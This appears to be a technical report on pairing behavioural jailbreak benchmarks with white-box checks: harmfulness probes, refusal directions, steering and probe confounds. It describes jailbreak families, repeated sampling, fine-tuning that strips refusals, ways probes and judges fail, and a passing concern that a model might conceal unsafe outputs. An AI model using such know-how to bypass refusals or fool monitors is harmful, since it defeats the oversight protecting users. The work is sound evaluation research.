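# White-box checks on model internals as complements to behavioural safety benchmarks

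## What behavioural safety benchmarks measure, and what a look inside the model can add

A behavioural safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, mostly requests for harmful help, on which an evaluator scores a large language model by its written answers alone. In a white-box check, the evaluator reads the numbers the model computes while it processes a prompt, or changes those numbers and sees how the answer is affected. An evaluator who uses both needs to know what the white-box check adds, and above all whether a signal inside the model stays reliable on attacks nobody has tried yet, because scores based on answers are least reliable for those attacks.

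### How a benchmark produces its number

These benchmarks yield two figures. The refusal score is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share that the model complies with, according to a judge that is usually a keyword filter or another language model. Evaluators report ASR mainly for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Jailbreaks made by the same method form an attack family. For example, translations into rare languages are one family, and requests presented as fiction are another.

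The best-known benchmarks differ in their prompts. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 with images, of which 410 form a test set that nobody may use to tune an attack or a defence. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has 440 instructions spread evenly over 44 categories, because earlier collections leaned towards fraud and sexual content and had little on self-harm. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses 313 prompts with factually checkable answers, because older sets contained questions that no model could answer and others that models answered without any jailbreak.

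A model that refused everything would score perfectly on all of these. To detect this fault, called over-refusal, *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 100 harmful behaviours with a harmless one on the same topic. One pair consists of a plan for a fake charity and a question about firms that misused charitable donations. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, tests for the same fault with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

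Next the model has to answer, and the settings matter a good deal. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Under greedy decoding it always takes the likeliest, so the same prompt should give the same answer. Under sampling it draws at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up. HarmBench uses greedy decoding. For one harmful behaviour y and N test prompts x₁ to x_N it defines

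ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer and c is a classifier that returns 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Mazeika and colleagues also fixed the answer length at 512 tokens, because under the string-matching judges of earlier papers a change of length alone could move ASR by up to 30%.

Users of a deployed model usually get sampled answers and can ask again. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines ASR as the share of requests for which the judge counts at least one of K answers as a success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. The researchers sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from Meta, 100 times each. None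 of these requests had succeeded in their main test, but with 100 tries, half drew at least one answer that a model-based judge counted as harmful. Some of these successes may be judge errors, which accumulate by the same formula. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has about a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a hundred.

Benchmarks also disagree about what success is. For Xie and colleagues an answer counts as fulfilment if it contains content that directly helps with the unsafe request, even when it opens with an apology, and everything else counts as refusal. Souly and colleagues grade usefulness instead. Their judge decides whether the answer refuses, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

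score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A rambling answer that neither refuses nor explains anything scores 0, just as a refusal does, so the refusal score and attack success rate (ASR) for the same test may not add up to 100%.

### Where the score misleads

The most obvious gap in a behavioural benchmark is the prompts that nobody tried. An evaluator might hope that the tested prompts are a fair guide to the rest, and that weak spots found in one model also apply to another built in the same way. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly. The study started with 75 existing base models of 1 billion parameters, three for each of 25 pretraining datasets, which it calls data recipes. The three models for each recipe differed only in their random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of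 the training data. Chang and colleagues gave every base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which made 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a judge model called WildGuard labelled the answers. This gave each model a profile consisting of its rate of non-refusal on every prompt. They then correlated the profiles for each pair of models, correcting for the noise from taking only 20 samples per prompt.

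| What the two models share | Correlation of profiles | A prompt that breaks one model at least 9 times in 10 does the same to the other | A lead of 10 to 20 points for one attack template over another reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run (safety training reordered) | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Most of the drop comes with the new pretraining run, and different data adds little. The order of the three correlations was the same in all 25 recipes. The best of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the data. Even repeating a run from the same seed gave models whose profiles correlated with the original's at only about 0.84, because small differences in how the hardware computes grow during training. However,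 the data recipe explained about half of the variance in how often a model breaks, though with a very wide interval (12% to 70%).

A list of successful attacks is therefore evidence about one training run, and a developer who retrains from scratch on the same data has to attack the new model afresh. This conclusion is tentative, because all the models belong to one family and are tiny by present standards. WildGuard also mistook many refusals for compliance, so two of the authors labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. The gap in uncorrected correlation between the first two kinds of pair remained under the hand labels, at 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294), compared with 0.203 under WildGuard's labels for the same answers.

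Prompts may also be out-of-distribution, meaning that they come from a different source or method than the examples used to teach the model to refuse. To address this, Xie and colleagues (2024) rewrote each of their instructions in 20 ways, using slang, misspellings, persuasion, ciphers and languages such as Tamil, and found that refusal varied markedly with the wording. Newer models show the same weakness. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, gave no harmful answers to 50 plainly worded requests, according to a judge that followed the StrongREJECT instructions. When the researchers wrapped the same requests in a science-fiction story, half succeeded. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSight*, a toolkit that bundles more than 20 safety benchmarks, report that safety declined in every tier of model when prompts included images. Outsiders seldom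 know which attack families a developer used in safety training, so calling a test out-of-distribution is often an educated guess.

Developers can also train on the test, deliberately or by accident. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that a developer who knows the test cases can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Intent is hard to prove from outside, but Chang and colleagues encountered a clear case of accidental overlap. They drew their prompts from seven public sources, and some were already in their safety-training data, a public collection called Tülu 3 that includes jailbreaks gathered from real users. They dropped any prompt if more than half of its tokens fell in eight-token runs shared with a single training example. An evaluator who skips this step scores the model partly on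 cases it was trained on, and outsiders cannot do the check when the training data is secret.

Recent evidence suggests that the judge may be the largest source of error. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and put them to three small models. The attack success rate was 96.0% under keyword matching, 62.7% under a fine-tuned classifier and 2.7% under the StrongREJECT-style judge. They read the 50 final answers from one of the models, Vicuna-7B, and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English, with no refusal phrase and no help. The StrongREJECT-style judge was not always stricter than the classifier. On the science-fiction attack, it found a 37.3% success rate, while the classifier found no successes. The study has no human labels, so it cannot show which judge is right. The three procedures also chose among candidate answers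 in different ways, which probably accounts for part of the difference in their results.

Studies that compare automatic judges with human labels report very different accuracy. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 jailbreak answers and added 100 harmless examples from XSTest. Keyword matching agreed with these labels 56.0% of the time and the best judge model 90.7%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which audits four judge models against 6,642 human-labelled answers, reports accuracy close to chance. The judge that comes with HarmBench got as few as 45% right on one model's answers to plain requests. The results differ largely because *A Coin Flip for Safety* covers only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Its figures therefore describe the disputed cases, but these matter because an attack success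 rate is a count of flagged answers. By the paper's counts, the human labellers found only 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful, or about 22% (the text prints 78% beside this count, evidently with two percentages swapped). In Chang and colleagues' study, a human audit similarly lowered the mean non-refusal rate on jailbreaks from the 0.528 measured by WildGuard to 0.278.

### What there is to read inside a model

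Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the prompt into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. A layer reads the vectors of the current token and of those before it, computes an update and adds it to what was there:

h(next layer) = h(this layer) + update.

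This running vector, one for each token, is called the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token, which is the only part that shows up in the text.

Activations are useful to an evaluator because some properties of a text vary along a direction, which is a vector in the same space as the activations. The dot product r·h measures how far an activation h lies along a direction r, and is computed by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding up the products. An evaluator can easily compute a direction for harmfulness by subtracting the average activation over many harmless requests from the average over many harmful ones. This difference is called the refusal direction because moving activations along it influences whether the model refuses.

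A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. The most common kind learns a direction w and an offset b from labelled examples. For an activation vector h, it outputs σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A harmfulness probe is trained on harmful and harmless requests, and it flags a prompt when its output exceeds a threshold. Evaluators grade it on its true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR). If it flags 180 of 200 attacks and 20 of 1,000 harmless prompts, its TPR is 90% and its FPR is 2%. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it.

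AUROC sums up performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The same measure works for judges that score answers. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judge JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama-3.1-8B's answers, depending on the attack, so a different threshold would not have made it reliable.

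### Three questions behind one refusal score

With these tools, an evaluator can test separately whether the model represents a request as harmful, whether it refuses, and how small a change would make it comply. A refusal score measures only whether the model refuses, and only for the prompts in the benchmark.

The translated requests show why the first question matters. When Vicuna translated a harmful request back into English, it may have missed the harm because the language was unfamiliar, or it may have recognised the harm but taken its task to be translation. The text of the answer fits both explanations, but the first calls for broader language coverage and the second for a stronger link between recognising harm and refusing. Answering the third question distinguishes between models that look equally safe. Llama 2 refused all 50 plain requests when asked in the ordinary way but complied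 with up to half of them over 100 tries, so its perfect score on the first try was a poor measure of how close it was to failing.

Whether models encode recognition of harm separately from refusal is an open research question. In the literature that Chang and colleagues review, one account places refusal in a single direction, another in a cone of a few dimensions, and a third describes a refusal signal encoded separately from harm. If the third is right, a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, and a probe could catch attacks that get past refusal. The case for using probes alongside benchmarks depends largely on this possibility.

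Checks on a model's internals come in two kinds. Static checks, the first kind, only observe the model. The diagnostic half of *DeepSight*, for example, measures how far apart the activations for safe, harmful and borderline prompts lie, among other things, without changing the weights. Zhang and colleagues report that both too little and too much separation were associated with weaker robustness, so greater separation does not necessarily mean a safer model. Static checks can also provide evidence that a model lacks information it would need to misbehave. Casper and colleagues take the example of a model that might flatter its user's politics. If no classifier can tell from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than any number of answers that don't flatter the user. However, one classifier's failure does not show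 that the information is missing.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. To test that, an evaluator needs an intervention check, which changes activations or weights and measures how behaviour responds. The evaluator can add a direction to the activations (steering), remove one (ablation), inject noise, or fine-tune the model on a few examples. If the model stops refusing when a direction is removed, its refusals depended on that direction. The size of the change needed to stop the refusals is a direct measurement for the third question. It is also harder for a developer to build a model to pass an intervention check than a static one. An easily overlooked drawback is that the evaluator still has to decide whether the changed model's answers are harmful, which again requires a judge, with all the errors described above. A probe that reads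 the request needs labels only for requests, and those are much easier to get right.

### Who can look inside

Anyone with suitable hardware can run all these checks on a model whose weights are public, and developers can run them on their own models. Everyone else is limited by their access, which Casper and colleagues sort into levels. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities of the next token. White-box access lets an auditor fine-tune the model and see its weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change to any number in the model would alter the output). Outside-the-box access covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results. A customer or academic who has only a paid interface to a closed model has black-box access, or slightly more. *DeepSight*'s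 benchmarks run on commercial models over the internet, but its diagnostic tools need the weights.

Outside evaluators who negotiate with a developer fall between these positions. According to Casper and colleagues, the publicly known external audits of leading proprietary systems had, as of January 2024, involved black-box access and limited documentation. The usual objection to granting more access is that the weights might leak. Casper and colleagues answer that a developer can let auditors run white-box tools on its own servers without copying the model, host them on site in a secured room like those used for nuclear inspectors, or bind them with confidentiality terms like those for financial auditors.

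*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access avoids some of the risks of deeper access, works for any model whatever its design, and tests the system as users will meet it. The paper also calls the results guaranteed to be faithful to behaviour in practice, but this holds only if the model does not recognise a test and act differently. Its position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, because setting a minimum does not rule out deeper access. Both papers leave open how much access a given risk calls for. In the meantime, Casper and colleagues ask auditors to disclose what access they had, because a clean result from prompts alone does not mean the same as one from prompts, probes and perturbation.

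## Training a probe for harmfulness

An evaluator with white-box access can train a harmfulness probe on a few hundred labelled prompts without changing the model. The choice of prompts, and of the tokens whose activations the probe uses, can matter as much as the choice of classifier.

### From labelled prompts to a score

Harmful prompts usually come from public benchmarks, and harmless ones from collections of everyday instructions. Ideally the two sets differ only in harmfulness, because a probe will use any difference that separates them, including wording or topic. One way to get close to this is to use matched pairs. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained a deception probe on two copies of half-finished factual statements, one preceded by an instruction to be honest and the other by an instruction to be deceptive.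 Subtracting one copy from the other cancels out whatever they share. Another way is to include harmless prompts that look like attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes on Google's Gemini models that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The harmless training prompts include questions about how well-known data breaches happened.

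The evaluator then runs the model on every prompt and saves the residual-stream activations at one layer, for one token or all tokens. The model does not have to generate an answer.

Evaluators usually choose which layer to probe by testing several. Bajwa and Poesio divided their training data into five parts, trained a probe on four of them at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had served once as the test set. They kept the layer with the highest AUROC, or the earliest such layer if there was a tie. This was layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and 20 for high-stakes situations. The best depth also varies between models. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used layer 31 of 80 in a larger Llama model, so a layer number from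 another study is only a starting point.

The simplest probe is a difference in means. With μ for the average activation of a class,

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless), and score(h) = r·h.

Logistic regression instead searches for the weights w and offset b that best predict the labels. It outputs p(h) = σ(w·h + b) and minimises

−Σ [yᵢ log p(hᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(hᵢ))] + λ‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The sum grows quickly when the probe is confident and wrong. The last term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to latch on to quirks of a few examples.

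An invented example with two-entry activations shows how the methods can disagree. Suppose two harmful prompts give (3, 2) and (7, 6), and two harmless ones give (0, 1) and (4, 5). The means are (5, 4) and (2, 3), so their difference is r = (3, 1). The harmful prompts score 11 and 27, and the harmless ones 1 and 17. With the threshold at 14, the score of the point halfway between the means, the probe catches one harmful prompt, misses the other and raises one false alarm. Three of the four harmful-harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

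In these invented data, the first entry is larger than the second for harmful prompts and smaller for harmless ones. Logistic regression can learn this pattern. Weights near w = (2, −2), with b = 0, give both harmful prompts an output of 0.88 and both harmless ones 0.12. A new prompt at (3, 1) scores 10 on the difference in means, below the threshold, but 0.98 on the logistic regression.

The difference in means went wrong because both entries rise and fall together in both classes, and the method does not correct for that shared variation. Logistic regression is more flexible, but this also makes it easier to overfit. Real activations have thousands of entries, so it can almost always separate a few hundred training prompts perfectly, partly by chance. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests on data from other sources, logistic regression had a higher AUROC than the best difference in means for deception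 (0.722 against 0.696) and for high-stakes situations (0.774 against 0.737). For sycophancy, a difference in means did best, at 0.879. These gaps are small and come from one model, so fitting both is sensible.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Before a chat model reads a request, software adds template markers after it to end the user's turn and open the assistant's. A token's activation can draw on every earlier token, so activations at the last token of the request and at the last marker can both reflect the whole request. Research on refusal had mostly read activations at the last marker. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that a harmfulness probe should read the last token of the request instead.

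The starting point was that models refuse less when the closing markers are missing. On AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, removing the markers cut the refusal score from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2. This suggests that part of the decision to refuse forms while the model processes the markers. The evidence is not conclusive, because a prompt without the markers is also in an unfamiliar format, which can itself weaken refusal.

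A more direct test used requests that the models had handled wrongly, either harmful ones they accepted or harmless ones they refused, such as a question about how to "strangle" financial options. At each position, Zhao and colleagues computed one centre for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it accepted, then checked which centre the mistakes were closer to. At the last token of the request, the mistakes were mostly closer to the centre that matched their harmfulness, but at the last marker they were closer to the one that matched the model's response. Of all the positions tried, only the last token of the request sorted both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in all three models. The accepted harmful requests seem to have been gathered separately for the two positions, though, which makes the comparison slightly less well controlled.

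The same subtraction therefore gives different directions at different tokens. Subtracting harmless from harmful activations at the last token of the request gives a harmfulness direction, and subtracting accepted from refused activations at the last marker gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged only about 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Adding either one to harmless requests could still make a model refuse. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time and the refusal direction 100%, each at its best layer.

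The harmfulness direction and the refusal direction can both cause refusals, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which they would have opposite effects. In their reply inversion experiment, they followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model should answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so a model that judges a request harmful has to give the answer that sounds like agreement. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

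This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement. The evidence that the refusal direction does not affect that judgement is weaker. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every token of the input, because it had little effect otherwise. A push towards "No" near the end of the prompt could hide an earlier change of judgement.

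Later work mostly supports the separation between harmfulness and refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) finds a cosine of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, and a harmfulness reading that separates the classes by about five standard deviations. *HARC* (2026) compares five model families and finds that the two directions are most clearly separated in Llama and Gemma and more entangled in Mistral and Qwen.

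Reading at the end of the request also poses a practical problem, because requests end in different tokens. In 71 of the 75 pretraining runs that Chang and colleagues examined, the token that ended the instruction explained how far a prompt lay along the harmfulness direction. Their models were small and their prompts were jailbreaks, so the result may not generalise, but it is easy to check. An evaluator can restrict the comparison of scores to prompts with the same final token and see whether the probe still works.

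### Latent Guard, a detector from 200 prompts

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness signal into a detector called Latent Guard. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and computed the two centres at the last token of the request in each of the model's L layers. A new prompt gets the score

(1/L) Σ [cos(h, harmful centre) − cos(h, harmless centre)],

where the sum runs over the layers and cos is cosine similarity. A positive score means harmful. Nothing is trained beyond the averages, and the detector needs no second model.

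They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta fine-tuned to classify unsafe text. The underlying model had handled every test prompt wrongly, so a detector that copied the model's refusals would have scored zero.

| Underlying model | Detector | Jailbreak: adversarial suffix | Jailbreak: persuasion | Jailbreak: template | Harmless but refused | Harmful but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
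| Llama 2 | Llama Guard 3 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 84.4% | 45.5% |
| Llama 2 | Latent Guard | 100.0% | 41.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2% | 6.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3 | Latent Guard | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100.0% | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8% | 17.8% | 91.4% | 50.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2 | Latent Guard | 100.0% | 75.0% | 53.5% | 91.6% | 54.6% |

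The figures are the share of prompts classified correctly. Latent Guard did much better on persuasion, where the attacker rewrites a request to include arguments for answering it, but it still missed between a quarter and more than half of those prompts. Some of these jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness score itself. On Qwen2, Latent Guard also caught only about half of the jailbreaks that put a request inside a role-play template.

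It did worse on text from unfamiliar sources. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version flagged only 21.5% of the sexual content, compared with 92.4% for Llama Guard 3. After the researchers added a small number of harmful examples from that dataset (they mention 50), the figure rose to 94.1%, and detection of violence rose from 37.2% to 88.3%. Those results cover harmful text only, so a detector that flagged nearly everything would score just as well. The Llama 2 version did flag too much safe text on ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations, where it caught 72.7% of unsafe prompts but recognised only 35.3% of safe ones as safe.

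One likely reason for the failures is that models represent different kinds of harm along different directions. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the average for the corresponding refusal directions was 0.89. Subtracting the harmfulness direction for political campaigning made the model call hateful requests harmless in at most 32% of cases, compared with 100% when the direction for hateful requests was subtracted. A probe trained on a few kinds of harm may therefore not detect others.

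The results on tampering are more encouraging. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness score for these requests barely changed. This was one narrow attack on models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues warn that larger models may differ.

### One token or many

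A probe can also pool over all the tokens of a prompt. The simplest version averages the scores of the tokens. An MLP probe passes each activation through a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron) before averaging, so it can pick up properties that do not lie along one direction. An attention probe learns which tokens to weigh most:

score = Σ aⱼ (v·hⱼ), with aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ),

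where hⱼ is the activation of token j, and q and v are learned vectors. A multi-max probe takes the single highest value of v·hⱼ in the prompt, and adds up the results for several learned vectors v. In Kramár and colleagues' versions of the attention and multi-max probes, the activations first go through a small network as well.

The tests show each design's strengths and weaknesses on very long prompts. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code, and the long attacks hid a harmful request in similar material. Except where noted, the probes were trained only on short prompts.

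| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of token scores | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Multi-max | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Attention within a sliding window, highest window kept | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

Averaging over a million harmless tokens hides a short harmful request, and attention weights learned on short prompts hardly help. Taking the maximum avoids this problem, but the more tokens there are, the more likely one is to score high by accident. The sliding window is a compromise that averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result. Training on long prompts works about as well but raised the cost of training 22-fold. Kramár and colleagues also trained each probe from 100 random starting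 points and kept the best, which helped far less than a better design.

On texts of ordinary length, the best probe design depends on where in the text the evidence appears. McKenzie and colleagues compared six designs for spotting high-stakes conversations. Attention, softmax (which gives more weight to high-scoring tokens) and plain averaging did best, while using only the last token did consistently poorly, probably because the stakes depend on the whole conversation. Plain averaging did best when there was little training data. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, where replies differ almost only in their final words, using the last token worked best. Tillman and Mossing (2025, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*) also found that, in a version of GPT-4o, reading the last token worked better than averaging raw activations over tokens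 or taking their maximum.

Training the probe on a single token's activations is a reasonable starting point for benchmark prompts, which are mostly a few sentences long. This takes few examples, and Zhao and colleagues' results give some idea of what the probe's output means. But a jailbreak that disturbs the activations at that token could mislead the probe. Long documents and conversations require pooling activations across tokens.

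### Asking the model to classify before reading it

An evaluator can also prompt the model to assess the passage being probed. In what they call prompted probing, Tillman and Mossing added a question to the end of each passage, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a probe on the last token before the model's answer. They tested this on expert-labelled moderation data, true and false answers to factual questions, and film reviews, and it generally needed the fewest training examples. Probes trained on English passages also performed relatively well in other languages. The model's own yes-or-no answer was a strong baseline, which probes beat only with enough training data.

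That study did not show which part of the question helps. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested this with a series of suffixes, each adding one element to the last. They used 13 benchmarks, nine with malicious prompts (harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions planted to hijack a model) and four with only harmless ones. For each benchmark, they trained on the other 12 and tested on that one. The table gives the average change in AUROC compared with no suffix, in points of 0.01, for a logistic regression that reads one token.

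| Suffix | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Make a decision, in prose | +2.14 | −0.25 | +0.41 |
| Classify by grammar | +2.00 | +0.85 | +2.33 |
| Classify by length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
| Classify as A or B, with no meaning given | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

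The best gains were close to 4 points. On Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels A and B scored within 2 points of "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin conclude that the format of a classification task improves the ranking and the named criterion hardly matters. The improvement was largest where the probe was initially weak. On the HarmBench prompts, for example, Llama's AUROC rose from 0.809 to 0.911. Qwen had the highest average AUROC without a suffix and gained the least on average.

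The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. A suffix about classifying by length has the same format as the malicious-or-benign suffix, yet it made the Llama probe worse. With pooled probes, any added text seems to help. On Llama at layer 31, the unrelated fact raised AUROC by 1.1 to 1.8 points across four pooled designs, and the malicious-or-benign suffix raised it by 1.3 to 2.5. Some of the benefit may come from giving every prompt the same ending. This would also remove the variation in final tokens that caused problems for Chang and colleagues' harmfulness direction.

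The criterion does seem to matter when false alarms must be rare. At a false-positive rate of 1%, naming the real classes raised the true-positive rate on Llama by 19.6 points, while the labels A and B lowered it by 8.4. On Gemma, both raised it, by 24.2 and 17.6 points respectively, and on Qwen there was almost no difference. David and Fomin treat the size of these effects as uncertain but recommend naming the real classes. The suffix adds little computation. The model processes its 29 tokens after the user's message, the probe reads the last one, and the software then deletes the suffix from the model's working memory, so the user gets the same answer as they would without it.

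Tillman and Mossing raise a different worry about prompted probing. If training had given a model a reason to conceal unsafe outputs, asking about those outputs might trigger the concealment. They saw no sign of this in their tests, where the probe detected the model's own false answers well, but those models had no strong incentive to hide anything. A probe that reads the original prompt without an added question avoids this risk.

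## Checking that the probe reads harm and not wording or topic

A harmfulness probe can sort its test prompts almost perfectly without detecting harm if its harmful and harmless examples also differ in wording or topic. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found this in *False Sense of Security*, where they trained probes on the last token's activation in the last layer of seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts.

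The researchers then tested the probes on datasets not used in training. They trained the probes on harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Depending on the model and the training set, the probes flagged between 0% and 30.5% of the requests in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench.

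Four checks help an evaluator find out what a probe is reading before relying on it.

### Step 1: Compare the probe with a word count

The evaluator trains a second classifier on the text of the training prompts alone and tests it on the same test prompts as the probe. If it does as well as the probe, the test is no evidence that the activations add anything to the text.

Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes, a classifier that counts single words and short word sequences (n-grams) and treats each count as separate evidence for one class or the other. Its accuracy on test prompts from the training datasets was between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. Because word counts separate these prompts so easily, a probe's high accuracy on them is very little evidence that it detects harm, though this does not prove that the probes also relied on word counts.

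A fairer comparison needs prompts whose words do not reveal whether they are harmful. XSTest suits this because its safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, as in questions about killing a Python process and killing a person. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, using four base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions). Each test used a type of prompt that the probe had not seen, together with its unsafe counterpart. The text-only baselines were logistic regressions on words, word pairs or short runs of characters, giving rarer ones more weight, and a score based on prompt length alone. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text-only classifier, so the activations did contain information beyond the words.

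That advantage partly depended on the test set. Tsatsos also ran the probes on 2,474 prompts from Alpaca and OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. On these prompts, the probes' lead over the text-only classifier shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, depending on the model. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

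The baseline should include features other than words, such as a text's length and its position in the conversation. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, examined probes meant to detect prompt injections in the text an AI agent reads. In the standard evaluation of these probes, length and position alone gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, without using the model.

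### Step 2: Keep the wording and take out the harm

In this check, the evaluator rewrites harmful prompts to make them harmless while keeping their sentence structure. A probe that reads harm should stop flagging them. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite the prompts, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". They trained each probe on one of four harmful datasets plus everyday prompts from either Alpaca or Dolly, then tested it on the rewritten prompts. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these as harmless.

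GPT-4o then rephrased the rewritten AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, keeping the harmless content but changing the sentence patterns. The table gives the share of prompts classified correctly by probes trained with Alpaca.

| Model | Dataset | Original, harmful | Rewritten, harmless | Rewritten and rephrased, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
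| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The last two columns both contain harmless requests, so the large difference between them must come mostly from phrasing. The problem was not specific to the main probes, which were support vector machines. On Gemma, logistic regression and a small neural network also classified only about 23% to 30% of the rewritten prompts correctly. Individual words also affected the results, and the probes wrongly flagged between 40% and 80% of XSTest's safe prompts as harmful.

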